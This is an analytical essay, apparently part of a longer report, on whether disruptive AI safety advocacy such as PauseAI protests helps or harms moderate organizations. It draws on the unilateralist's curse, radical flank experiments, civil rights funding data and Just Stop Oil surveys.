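Nate Soares's essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (MIRI, 2025) disputes the idea that AI safety groups need more restraint, though it never mentions the unilateralist's curse. Soares thinks that many people who fear human extinction talk to politicians about smaller dangers because those seem more respectable. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds, and their boldest remarks were along the lines of AI perhaps helping Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with a much larger worry, that superintelligence could wipe everyone out and that this might start within three years.

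Soares's main evidence is the early response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But few of the celebrities who received unsolicited emails replied, most people working in AI declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not yet do so in public. The endorsements show that some well-placed people will publicly support a blunt warning, but not how such a warning affects a bill or other organizations that ask for something milder.

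The essay also describes a dispute over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. A friend of Soares who had helped draft the bill concluded that a slightly milder version might have become law. Soares concluded that the bill was too mild to be believed, because people who truly expected extinction would hardly ask for annual reports. He concedes that the veto was consistent with both views. The friend later found the book's endorsements surprising, but pointed out that blunt language working in 2025 does not mean it would have worked in 2023.

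Readers raised other doubts in the LessWrong comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. One asked who would have switched to supporting a stronger SB 1047, and attributed Washington's new openness almost entirely to progress in AI. Soares recalled predicting that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would improve the public conversation, though he admitted this memory might be hindsight. Another reader argued that someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% can't honestly just say "stop", because a movement to stop AI could make many possible futures worse. The reader compared this to Iranian leftists demanding an end to the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it.

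Other comments suggested that the field had been too quiet. A contributor to a report written mostly in 2023 remembered strong resistance to including the words "extinction" and even "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), but thought that by 2025 honesty no longer had such serious consequences. The person who selected the essay for the forum's curated list regretted some of their past caution and blamed it partly on warnings from people in the field. These are individual memories, and people who regret their silence are more likely to comment on an essay about courage. Still, the comments show that some people in AI safety faced pressure to conform.

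Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, describes how ControlAI went ahead with a plan to talk to British lawmakers about extinction and superintelligence, although some people had warned of "downside risks" and recommended current issues instead. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign for binding regulation. Alfour, who is part of ControlAI, concludes that the advice was wrong. The results count against a prediction that lawmakers would refuse to listen, but they provide little evidence about whether the campaign made other groups' work easier or harder. The people who warned of downside risks may have meant harm to other groups' work.

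### The same argument among advocates for digital minds

Advocates for AI systems that might deserve moral consideration have discussed the unilateralist's curse more directly, mostly to recommend patience. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* lists steps that might provoke a lasting backlash if taken too early, including starting an AI rights movement and treating indifferent organizations as enemies. A group about to take such a step before anyone else should treat being first as evidence that it is too early, and err toward waiting longer than it thinks best.

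The essay also suggests a bargain. Suppose one organization wants to start an AI rights movement and another wants to lobby Congress, and each thinks the other's plan would interfere with its own. If both would rather do patient technical work than have the movement and the lobbying happen at once, they can agree to do the technical work, without either admitting that its first choice was a mistake.

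A simpler precaution is to ask whether others have already had the same idea and, if so, why they haven't acted on it. Sometimes they know of a danger, but they may also just never have tried. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an advocate asked other people in AI governance about speaking to congressional staffers and found that the vast majority had never done it. Their inaction was therefore weak evidence that such meetings did harm. The advocate also described an easy way to consult others, which was to write down the reasoning, the people consulted and the known risks, and send the document to some colleagues.

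### What decides between restraint and candor

A group can defer to others in what it does and still disagree with them, but this is harder when the action is saying what it thinks. A group that cancels a stunt can still tell its allies why it would have worked, but a researcher who hides an honest estimate of the risk deprives everyone else of information they need to form their own. *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) claims that many safety-minded employees of AI companies would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence to the current race, and urges them to say so publicly. If they stay silent, colleagues guessing how a vote on the question would go will probably count them as favoring the race.

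A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* suggested the motto "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally". For AI safety groups, this would mean stating their own beliefs freely but consulting others before taking steps that commit people besides themselves. The motto fits the model fairly well, since one more honest opinion among hundreds rarely settles anything and its author can revise it. A single group may be enough to tie the cause to a political party, and that may be very hard to reverse. The distinction is less clear for a famous organization, because newspapers may report its opinion as the view of the whole field.

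The case for restraint is also stronger when the other groups share the acting group's goals and have seriously considered the proposed action. Consulting groups with different goals is still somewhat useful. Before a planned protest, PauseAI could ask organizations that favor continued AI development whether they would lose meetings because of it, and then decide how much that matters.

People disagree most about whether AI safety groups currently speak too much or too little. The experiments by Lewis and colleagues found that people usually act alone too often, but their participants did not have funders and colleagues telling them to stay quiet. Soares and Alfour describe that pressure, though both run or promote campaigns that depend on speaking out. Nobody has measured whether the pressure to stay quiet outweighs the tendency to act alone in AI safety, and the answer could differ between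 a nonprofit that relies on access to AI companies and a protest group that relies on attention. If a senator's aide asks an institute for an honest estimate of the risk, the institute can give one without consulting anybody. It has much more reason to consult other groups before endorsing a candidate, because voters may associate the candidate's party with organizations that never chose it.

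## Experiments on whether radical groups help or harm moderate ones

If PauseAI planned a blockade, a research institute could only guess whether it would lose meetings in the Senate as a result. Psychologists and political scientists have tested a simpler form of the question, mostly with invented climate and animal rights groups. Participants read about two organizations in the same movement. One of them uses radical tactics in some versions of the text and peaceful tactics in others. The experimenters then compare support for the other organization across the versions.

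The more extreme part of a movement is its *radical flank*. "Radical" and "moderate" describe how an audience sees the groups, not which of them is right. A group can be radical in its tactics (blocking roads), its agenda (demanding an end to all fossil fuels within a year), or both.

### Contrast and assimilation

In theory, a radical group can help or harm a moderate one. It can help through *contrast*, when people judge the moderate group by comparison with the radical one. Someone who has just read about activists throwing stones may find people with a petition quite reasonable and support them more. This is a positive radical flank effect. The radical group can do harm through *assimilation*, when people transfer their view of it to groups they consider similar. The same reader may decide that environmentalists are dangerous and trust the petitioners less. This is guilt by association,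 or a negative radical flank effect. The senator's aide who postpones the institute's visit after a stunt is an example of assimilation. It would be contrast if the stunt made the institute's proposals look modest to the aide. The same person can respond in both ways, and a survey will measure only the net effect.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, proposed how contrast might work. One group's radical tactics would make the other group look less radical. Because most people think of themselves as reasonable, they would identify more with a group that looks reasonable, meaning that they feel similar to its members, and so support it more. Under assimilation, the radical tactics would instead make the other group look more radical, so people would identify with it less and support it less.

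Historical studies, such as Herbert Haines's work on the funding of civil rights groups, have trouble establishing whether radical tactics came before or after moderate success. Activists may turn to extreme tactics because a moderate rival is already winning the public's attention, and the radicals will then seem to have caused that success. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly choosing who reads about a radical group.

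### Two experiments that found a gain

Simpson and colleagues ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. In the first experiment, 1,116 people read about two animal rights groups. Everyone read the same description of the second group, People Against Cruelty to Animals, which held demonstrations with singing, chanting and speeches outside factory farms and company headquarters. Some participants read that the first group held peaceful marches and teach-ins. Others read that it blocked traffic, kept people out of meat producers' offices, doused delivery trucks with blood and entrails, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers.

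The experimenters also varied the first group's demands independently of its tactics. The group wanted either better conditions on farms and less meat-eating, or a complete end to the human use of animals. This produced four versions of the text, which let the experimenters separate the effect of tactics from the effect of demands.

The second experiment had the same design and 1,656 participants, and this time the researchers registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance. Depending on the condition, the first group, Climate Action Today, wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. It either marched peacefully or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. The second group, Global Warming Warning, always lobbied governments, sponsored petitions and demonstrated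 peacefully.

The table shows how participants rated the unchanging moderate group. The last column gives each difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary, to make results on different scales comparable.

| Rating of the moderate group | Other group's tactics were radical | Other group's tactics were moderate | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
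| *Animal rights (7-point scale)* | | | |
| How radical its tactics seem | 2.15 | 2.28 | −0.13 |
| Identification | 4.44 | 4.09 | +0.20 |
| Support | 5.25 | 5.01 | +0.14 |
| *Climate (100-point scale)* | | | |
| How radical its tactics seem | 14.94 | 19.14 | −0.21 |
| Identification | 59.02 | 53.78 | +0.17 |
| Support | 73.15 | 69.31 | +0.14 |
| Willingness to act for it | 53.13 | 48.88 | +0.13 |

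All the differences are small and consistent with a contrast effect, in which radical tactics make a moderate group look better. With a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, a randomly chosen person who read about radical tactics has about a 54% chance of rating the moderate group more highly than a randomly chosen person who didn't. With no effect, the chance would be 50%.

The group that used radical tactics lost far more support than the moderate group gained. In the animal rights experiment, support for it was 2.99 when its tactics were radical and 3.94 when they were moderate, a loss of 0.95 points, or about 0.49 standard deviations. The moderate group gained 0.24 points. Four moderate groups would each have to gain that much to offset the loss, and the experiment included only one.

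Radical demands reduced support for the first animal rights group even more than radical tactics did, from 4.46 to 2.53, or about 1.1 standard deviations. But they had no detectable effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. They slightly raised identification with the moderate group in the first experiment but not in the second. Contrast therefore doesn't simply increase with people's dislike of the radicals. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders notice what a group has done more than its stated aims, which it can word to make itself look good.

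Real radical groups often differ from moderate ones in both respects. When the first group was radical in both, support for the moderate group averaged 5.17 and 72.80 in the two experiments, compared with 4.90 and 68.44 when the first group was moderate in both. Radical tactics alone produced gains of about the same size. The effects of radical tactics didn't depend on whether participants were Republicans, Democrats or independents.

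The design of these experiments limits what they can show. Every participant read about two groups, so the experiments compare a moderate group paired with a radical one to a moderate group paired with a peaceful one, but never test a moderate group on its own. The researchers measured how much participants identified with a group but did not manipulate it, and people may identify with a group because they already support it. Simpson and colleagues also warn that participants read about both groups in quick succession, which probably made them more likely to contrast the two. After a longer gap, participants might have forgotten the details of the first group but carried a bad impression of it over to the second.

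The second experiment also showed a hint of assimilation. Participants who read about radical tactics thought other people supported the moderate group more, and participants who believed this tended to support it more themselves. When the researchers controlled for this belief, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support was negative. Radical tactics may therefore have caused some guilt by association, but contrast outweighed it.

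### What the activists and their cause lose

The best-established result in this research is that radical groups lose support for themselves when they use extreme tactics. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments on extreme protest, defined as action that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. The experiments covered various movements, including animal rights and anti-abortion movements, and tactics such as blocking highways and vandalizing property. Participants gave less support to movements that used the more extreme tactics. They saw the actions as immoral, felt less emotional connection to the movement and identified with it less. The dilemma is that the same tactics attract publicity effectively.

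In five of the six experiments, participants also became less supportive of the movement's central cause, largely regardless of their earlier views. This is compatible with the gain that Simpson and colleagues found, because the earlier experiments measured attitudes toward the movement that had used the tactics and toward its cause, while Simpson and colleagues' later ones measured attitudes toward a separate organization.

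An earlier working paper on the dilemma, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, studied activists as well as the public. Self-identified activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they believed these would win popular support. If that belief is usually too optimistic, activists share an error that makes the unilateralist's curse worse, and a vote among them won't correct it.

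Researchers disagree more about the effect on the cause. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, describes an experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. It tested the effects of a peaceful march, occupying an office building, blocking public transportation and damaging infrastructure. Compared with a control condition, the extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. More severe protests caused larger reductions.

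*Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) found that blocking a street reduced support for a climate protest but hardly affected support for the activists' demands. The 1,698 participants in this German experiment read a fictional news report in which activists either demonstrated in a park beside the Ministry of Transport in Berlin or blocked the street next to the ministry. On an 11-point scale, support for the action was 8.0 in the park version and 5.9 in the street version. In a third version, a bystander used force against the activists, but this did not increase sympathy for them, and support for the action was 5.6.

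Jarren Nylund and colleagues found that extreme protest could help the cause, according to Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). They studied 178 psychology students in Australia and, separately, 511 people in the UK. Participants read about either a peaceful rally with placards or activists who blockaded and spray-painted a building. Whether the building was a fossil fuel company's headquarters or a shopping center or department store made no difference to people's judgments. In both studies, participants thought the extreme protesters less moral and supported them less. But in the British study, which asked more detailed questions, the extreme protest left people more concerned about climate change and more inclined to do something about it.

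Nylund suggested that the public separates climate activists from the fight against climate change, and that the issue is now too widely recognized for an unpopular protest to damage it. The French result counts against this as a general explanation, because support for specific climate policies did fall there. The results may differ partly because the studies asked different questions. A blockade could make people worry more about the climate but less willing to back a carbon tax, and attention and policy support can diverge in other campaigns too.

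These experiments also all leave out one benefit of disruption, which is that it attracts news coverage, because participants read about the protest whether or not it would have reached the news. Clara Vandeweerdt, who studies climate activism, told the University of Copenhagen (2025) that even a large peaceful march struggles to get media coverage. Participants may therefore be reading about a peaceful march they would never have heard of outside the experiment.

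### Later tests of the gain for moderate groups

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a peaceful group gets more support when presented beside a violent one, and whether a violent group gets less support beside a peaceful one. Some participants read about two peaceful groups, some about two violent groups and some about one of each. The researchers measured support by people's willingness to join a protest, give money or share the group's posts.

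Their first study had 485 British participants and concerned a fictional university that was cutting back on environmentally friendly food. The peaceful group held a demonstration and emailed staff and students. The violent group harassed people who wouldn't sign its petition, and a security guard was hurt at its demonstration. On a 7-point scale, support for the peaceful group was 4.12 when it was presented alongside the violent group and 3.36 when it was presented alongside another peaceful one. The difference was 0.50 standard deviations, more than three times what Simpson and colleagues found. The comparison did not detectably reduce support for the violent group.

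Participants in this study saw the peaceful group as slightly *more* extreme, by 0.25 standard deviations, when it appeared beside the violent one, which fits badly with the proposed chain. They also identified with the peaceful group more, so people may warm to a moderate group without thinking it any milder, perhaps because they are choosing a side.

The second study asked 455 Americans about a dispute over fracking in Utah, and the results were nearly the reverse. The violent group's demonstration turned into a riot, and its members vandalized the mayor's house and destroyed company property. Support for this group was 1.91 when the other group was peaceful and 2.70 when both were violent, a difference of 0.54 standard deviations. The peaceful group gained only 0.16, which could have been chance. So moderate groups can also make radical ones look worse, and protesters might reasonably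 object when a research institute emphasizes how calm it is.

Dasch and colleagues report that both kinds of contrast appear in both studies when they adjust each group's ratings for what participants thought of the other group. This adjustment is questionable because the violence also changed what participants thought of the other group, so it compares people who would have differed in other ways.

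A gain of 0.16 is close to the 0.14 in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, but the second study was too small to detect it reliably. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, calculated that an 80% chance of detecting it would take 615 people in each condition, while Dasch and colleagues had about 150. Kane then repeated the food study with 127 Americans and found almost no difference in support for the peaceful group (0.03 standard deviations). With so few people, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.3 to a gain of about 0.4. It is evidence against a gain as large as 0.50 but gives little evidence for or against one of 0.14. Most of Kane's participants also ticked only one answer on questions that had two correct ones, so they may not have read carefully.

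*They're going too far*, a preprint, reports a larger experiment in Austria on how a moderate climate group's response to radicals affects support for it. The sample was 1,407 adults who were not activists, matched to the population on age, gender and region. The moderate group either endorsed another group's actions or distanced itself from them. When it distanced itself, pairing it with a radical group instead of a peaceful one raised support for it by about 0.48 standard deviations. When it endorsed the actions, the gain was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. Distancing itself from a peaceful group did not increase support for it. The experiment had no condition in which the moderate group stayed silent, which many organizations do in practice.

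The two other large studies found no gain for moderate groups. The French preprint reports no evidence that extreme protest increased support for a more moderate climate group. Joly and colleagues asked about Fridays for Future, the school strike movement, and found that the street blockade barely changed people's feelings toward it. The blockade also did not change their feelings toward climate activists in general or their likelihood of voting for any major party.

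| Study | Movement and country | Participants | Moderate group's gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, first | Animal rights, US | 1,116 | 0.14 |
| Simpson and colleagues, second | Climate, US | 1,656 | 0.14 |
| Dasch and colleagues, first | Campus food, UK | 485 | 0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, second | Fracking, US | 455 | 0.16 (could be chance) |
| Kane | Campus food, US | 127 | 0.03 (could be chance) |
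| *They're going too far*, moderates distance themselves | Climate, Austria | 1,407 in all | 0.48 |
| *They're going too far*, moderates endorse radicals | Climate, Austria | same sample | 0.07 (could be chance) |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Climate, France | 8,001 | none found |
| Joly and colleagues | Climate, Germany | 1,698 | none found |

None of these studies reports that a separate moderate group lost support overall. There is evidence that radical action reduces support for the activists themselves, and some evidence that it reduces support for their cause, but so far very little that it harms a clearly distinct organization through guilt by association.

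### Why the results differ

Sample size explains some of the disagreement. Detecting a gain of 0.14 four times out of five takes about 800 people in each condition, many more than Dasch and colleagues or Kane had. But sample size can't explain the French result. If the researchers divided their 8,001 participants evenly among the control condition and four protest conditions, each condition had about 1,600 people, enough to detect a gain of 0.1.

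Severity might explain some of these results, but not all of them. A mild protest may not be shocking enough to make other groups look reasonable, and the German blockade, the mildest of the radical tactics, did not help Fridays for Future. But the French protests also produced no gain, even though they included damage to infrastructure, and the riot in Utah helped the moderate group less than the harassment on campus did.

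How clearly the audience can tell the groups apart looks more promising. The Austrian experiment varied this directly, through the moderate group's own statements, and the gain depended on it. Dasch and colleagues point to a similar difference in their own materials, where the two fracking groups had once been a single group that split over tactics, while the campus groups had no such history. A shared past might make people suspect that the groups are still close. But it could also show that the moderates objected to violence strongly enough to leave, so this guess needs its own test.

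The effect of delay needs more study. Simpson and colleagues proposed varying the time between reading about one group and reading about the other, but none of the later experiments described here did so. In ordinary life, people may read the second report weeks later or never. Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026) argue in *Do Words Matter?* that people often read about one protest with no moderate group to compare it to, and they designed an experiment around that situation. Their 1,907 British participants could earn up to £2 by counting zeros in grids of numbers. They read a single news-style report about climate activists and then decided whether to give some of their earnings to a climate charity.

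This comes closer than any survey question to measuring what a protest does to another organization's income. When the report was neutral in tone, participants who read about radical tactics tended to find them less acceptable and less effective, and people with those opinions tended to give less. That result slightly favors assimilation. But the analysis was exploratory and the association is indirect, so it is weak evidence that the protest itself reduced donations to the charity. Participants who read a report with hostile wording also gave slightly less, but the difference could have been due to chance.

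The effect of a radical group may also depend on how much the audience sympathizes with the cause. In the fracking study, people with strong environmental views supported the peaceful group by half a point more when the other group was violent, while people with weak environmental views showed no difference. Almost everyone in the campus food study had strong environmental views, which could be why the average gain there was so large. Kane found a difference between more and less sympathetic people in the same direction, but neither that difference nor the one in the fracking study was large enough to rule out chance.

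Existing opinions could explain the German result. Most Germans had seen a lot of coverage of road blockades by 2023. Even among participants who read about the demonstration in the park, 23% later said that the activists had blocked a street. One more report was unlikely to change participants' opinions of Fridays for Future, but a report could more easily change opinions of an invented group that people know only from one paragraph.

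### What may not carry over to AI safety

Nobody appears to have run an experiment of this kind on AI protest groups. Applying the existing findings to AI safety means assuming people would react to it as they do to climate and animal rights, and some differences between the causes make that doubtful.

AI safety organizations are much harder to tell apart than the groups in the experiments. Participants read a description of each group under its own name and answered questions to show that they had understood it, and Dasch and colleagues removed those who failed. A newspaper reader who learns that "AI safety activists" have blocked an office isn't also given a description of METR or the Institute for Law & AI. Readers can contrast the activists only with a group they know of, and most people couldn't name one. Such a reader might form a poor impression of anything called AI safety and apply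 it to an institute months later, or might never hear of the institute.

The German result is also a poor guide to AI safety organizations because few people have a settled opinion of any of them. Fridays for Future was famous enough that one report about other people didn't change opinions of it. A single vivid event could move opinion of an AI safety organization further, in either direction.

The moderate groups in the experiments were campaigners who also demonstrated in public. An evaluator such as METR may not seem to belong to the same movement as protesters. Simpson and colleagues note that the boundaries of movements are vague and that flank effects might extend to neighboring movements. Contrast and assimilation could both fail to affect an institute that the public sees as scientific, at least until someone connects it to the movement.

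The finding about agendas is most relevant to PauseAI. If it carries over to AI safety, demanding a halt would lose PauseAI support without making an institute that wants mandatory testing any more popular. This should worry people who hope that calls for a halt will make testing look like the sensible compromise. But the experiments don't settle this, because participants rated organizations and nobody asked them whether a moderate bill seemed more acceptable after they had read about an extreme one.

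The experiments also did not survey the people who matter most to AI safety organizations, so a gain of 0.14 standard deviations among ordinary readers does not show whether a donor will renew a grant or an aide will cancel a meeting.

Support for AI safety may be less secure than support for climate action. If Nylund is right that climate policy withstands unpopular protests because the issue is so well established, AI policy has less of that protection. According to Wiblin, most people are already uneasy about AI but few treat it as a priority. A disruptive protest could therefore either raise their concern or make them lose interest in the policies the protesters want.

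An experiment could narrow this down fairly cheaply. It would need about 800 people in each condition to detect a gain as large as the one Simpson and colleagues found. Some participants would read only about a protest at an AI company, and others would read about both the protest and a testing institute. The researchers would vary whether the protesters blocked the doors or stood outside with placards, and whether they wanted a halt or mandatory tests. Asking half the participants about the institute immediately and the other half two weeks later would show whether any contrast effect lasts after people have forgotten the details of the protest.

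## What happened to moderate groups' support and donations in earlier movements

People in an experiment can say they support a moderate group without giving it any money. Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the term "radical flank effect", instead studied actual donations. He gathered income figures for seven American civil rights organizations from 1952 to 1970 to see whether the moderate ones gained or lost income as other parts of the movement became more radical.

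### Donations to civil rights groups

Haines counted only income from outside sources: individuals, churches, labor unions, foundations, corporations, government, and bodies such as fraternal societies. He treated a rise in moderate groups' outside income as a sign that radicals had helped them, and a fall as a sign of harm, according to *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, Morgan's (1990) review of his book. He ranked the National Urban League as the most moderate group, followed by the NAACP, the Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the Southern Regional Council, and Martin Luther King Jr.'s Southern Christian Leadership Conference. He ranked the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) as the two most radical.

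Moderate civil rights groups' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total income rose sharply during the 1960s. CORE and SNCC generally lost income after 1965. James Ozden, who ran Social Change Lab, wrote in *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it* (Waging Nonviolence, 2022) that the movement's funding grew to roughly five to seven times its initial level around the peak of radical action in the early 1960s. That action included the 1961 Freedom Rides against segregated buses. Most of the new money came from elite white donors, and moderate groups got more of it than radical ones. Inflation explains little of the growth, since American consumer prices rose by less than 50% between 1952 and 1970.

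Haines argued against the popular belief that militancy had turned white people against civil rights. If it had, moderate groups should have lost donations too. He thought that many white Americans had once seen even the NAACP as radical, and that it became acceptable to them when more radical groups appeared. He also pointed out that Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 in the middle of a racial crisis, and that these laws met old demands of the NAACP and the Urban League.

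In Haines's data, 46% of the outside income figures are estimated or missing, and Morgan could not tell how Haines had chosen the seven organizations. Haines's argument relies partly on the growing appeal of the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, but his income figures include neither group.

The timing also allows other explanations, because moderate groups' income began to rise four years before the Freedom Rides. Crediting earlier protests, such as the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 and 1956, would make the claim hard to test, since almost any rise in income would have some radical act before it. The moderates' success may also have come first and prompted the radical action, which is a common doubt about historical studies.

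Growing public concern could have raised donations without any contrast between groups. Ozden cites the political scientist Omar Wasow, who found that civil rights protests sharply increased the share of Americans who considered civil rights an important problem. Someone who began to care about segregation in 1961 might have given to the NAACP because it was the organization they had heard of. The protests would still have helped raise donations, but a large, orderly march might have done as much for the NAACP as a more confrontational protest.

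Changes inside foundations are another possible cause. Between 1965 and 1970, grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5% to 40% of the Ford Foundation's domestic program spending, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. The foundation had new leaders during these years, and its program staff pushed for more open support of racial justice groups. Radical protest may have influenced both, but income figures alone can't separate its effect from that of a new president with different priorities.

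It is also unclear which radicals caused the rise in donations. The Freedom Riders were nonviolent, while other accounts of Haines's work emphasize Black Power and urban riots. The Watts riot in Los Angeles happened in August 1965, too late to explain donations in the early 1960s. *Outcomes of Contemporary Black Protest and Violence* attributes both social reforms and a white backlash to the violence of the mid-1960s. Wasow likewise found that voters in counties close to violent protests were more likely to vote Republican, while more frequent nonviolent protest moved voters toward Democrats. A moderate group's donations could therefore have risen while its cause lost votes.

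### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

In November 2022 members of Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, climbed the gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, and disrupted traffic for most of a week. Social Change Lab had learned the dates in advance, so it was able to commission surveys just before and just after the protests. Markus Ostarek, Brent Simpson, Cathy Rogers and Ozden published the results in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024.

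The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 people on November 4, three days before the blockade began, and surveyed 1,415 of them again between November 14 and 21. The researchers asked how much people had heard about Just Stop Oil, and how much they supported and identified with Friends of the Earth, an older environmental charity that uses conventional methods. They then tested whether the people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose most also had the largest increases in support for and identification with Friends of the Earth.

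| Average rating, on a 7-point scale | Before | After | Change linked to each 1-point rise in awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification with Friends of the Earth | 3.98 | 4.06 | +0.14 (p = 0.004) |
| Support for Friends of the Earth | 4.35 | 4.41 | +0.09 (p = 0.007) |
| Support for climate policies | 4.28 | 4.49 | −0.05 (p = 0.19) |

The p-values mean that links this strong would be rare if awareness and attitudes to Friends of the Earth were unrelated. They don't mean that the effect was large. Average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, so even if the whole link were causal, the blockade would have raised identification by about 0.03 points and support by about 0.02. That is roughly a third of the increase in each. The rest must have had other causes. (These figures are in scale points, so the 0.14 is not comparable with the 0.14 standard deviations in the experiments by Simpson and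 colleagues.)

The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, an increase that Social Change Lab equates to 1.75 million people. But people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were no more willing to donate to Friends of the Earth, sign its petitions or join its events.

Nobody randomly chose who would hear more about Just Stop Oil, which limits what the survey can prove. Because it questioned the same people twice and the analysis uses only changes in their answers, a lifelong environmentalist who knows every climate group and likes most of them would not create a false link between awareness and sympathy. But anything that changed both during those two weeks could. For example, someone who started reading climate news because of COP27, the United Nations climate conference held from November 6 to 18, could have learned about the blockade and come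 to like Friends of the Earth for unrelated reasons.

Social Change Lab replies that such a person should also have become more supportive of climate policies, but awareness of Just Stop Oil had no positive link with that support. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about COP27, but it deals less well with a problem raised by a reader of the lab's report, that some people may claim to know about environmental groups to seem well informed. The lab had also asked about invented organizations, and about 60% of respondents said they had heard of them. If a respondent was keener in the second survey to look informed and friendly to environmental charities, both ratings would rise even if the blockade had no effect.

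The survey may also have created some of the contrast by describing the two groups one after the other. Social Change Lab acknowledges this, and thinks the radical flank effect may work best in large movements where the public can easily tell radicals from moderates. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) describe the survey's support for the effect as very small and regard the question as open.

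The blockade may have hardened some opponents. People who identified weakly with Friends of the Earth tended to support climate policies less as they heard more about Just Stop Oil, while people who identified strongly with it tended to support the policies more. This difference could have been due to chance. In earlier surveys, reported in *Disruptive climate protests in the UK*, the lab found no drop in policy support after Just Stop Oil blockaded oil depots in April 2022, although 56% of people opposed those protests and 18% supported them.

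### Movements with an armed wing

Donations and favorable opinions are useful only if they help a group achieve something. In *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (2015), Chenoweth and Schock criticize Haines for treating funding as success. They compared the results of 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence. In some of these countries, an armed group was fighting at the same time.

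| Armed group active during the campaign | Campaigns | Fully successful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 35 (60%) |
| Any | 48 | 22 (46%) |
| From within the movement | 29 | 12 (41%) |
| Separate from the movement | 19 | 10 (53%) |

Campaigns that ran alongside an armed group succeeded less often, but a gap this large would appear by chance about 14% of the time. The gap was wider when the fighters came from within the movement, though the evidence for this is also weak. A wider gap is what one would expect if people blame a campaign more for its own members' actions. Chenoweth and Schock found no significant effect in either direction after allowing for factors such as the country's level of democracy. They call their results suggestive because there were so few campaigns.

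After adjusting for country size, campaigns with an armed group attracted about 50,000 participants on average, compared with 100,000 for campaigns without one. Larger campaigns won more often, so armed groups could reduce a campaign's chances of winning by keeping ordinary people at home. But some supporters may also take up arms because their campaign has failed to draw crowds, and these figures are not enough to tell which came first.

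Chenoweth and Schock's four case studies were just as mixed. Armed groups clearly damaged the failed 1988 uprising in Burma and the South African campaign against apartheid from 1952 to 1961. In the Philippines from 1983 to 1986 and in South Africa from 1983 to 1994, they both helped and harmed nonviolent campaigns that eventually won. Chenoweth and Schock also cite William Gamson's study of 53 American protest groups from 1800 to 1945, in which less militant organizations were no more likely to succeed when a more militant one was present.

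These groups killed people, so the results provide little evidence about protests that block roads. But they are evidence against the general claim that a movement needs frightening radicals before anyone will negotiate with its moderates.

### When governments punish the whole movement

A government can respond to one group's protests with laws that restrict every group. Ozden, who broadly supports disruptive protest, links the blockades by Extinction Rebellion and Insulate Britain to a British policing bill with heavier penalties for nonviolent protesters. A campaign against an animal testing laboratory in the early 2000s led to similar legislation. Groups that had never blocked a road then had to plan their demonstrations under stricter rules, even if nobody confused them with the disruptive groups.

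Berglund and colleagues found that politicians cited Just Stop Oil in parliamentary debates to justify wider powers for the police and courts. But in February 2022, before the group became known, 63% of people already supported plans to criminalize tactics such as blocking roads. According to police statistics, officers used the new powers mainly against Just Stop Oil, the group that had provoked the crackdown. It is unknown how many people the laws deterred from joining other protests.

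Public support for punishing protesters depended on whether the question named a specific group. In the researchers' 2023 survey, only 29% chose prison as the right penalty for nonviolent but disruptive protest in general. In a 2024 poll, a majority welcomed the sentences given to Just Stop Oil's jailed activists. The same public could therefore think slightly better of Friends of the Earth while approving of jail for activists who shared its cause.

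Violence within a movement makes repression easier to defend. Chenoweth and Schock explain that soldiers' attacks on unarmed crowds often increase sympathy for the protesters, but people see force against armed rebels as more legitimate. Some governments may even plant agents in a peaceful movement to start violence.

Most AI safety organizations don't hold demonstrations, so a law against blocking roads would hardly affect METR or Redwood Research. It would affect PauseAI, including its lawful marches. A research institute would be similarly affected if an AI company responded to a blockade by admitting fewer outsiders to its offices or sharing unreleased models with fewer of them.

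### Public sympathy and a handful of donors

Civil rights groups could raise money from churches, unions and many individual supporters, and they had a large constituency that could vote, march and boycott. AI safety organizations have a much smaller constituency and, as the funding figures showed, depend mostly on a few large donors, so a change in public opinion affects their budgets only indirectly.

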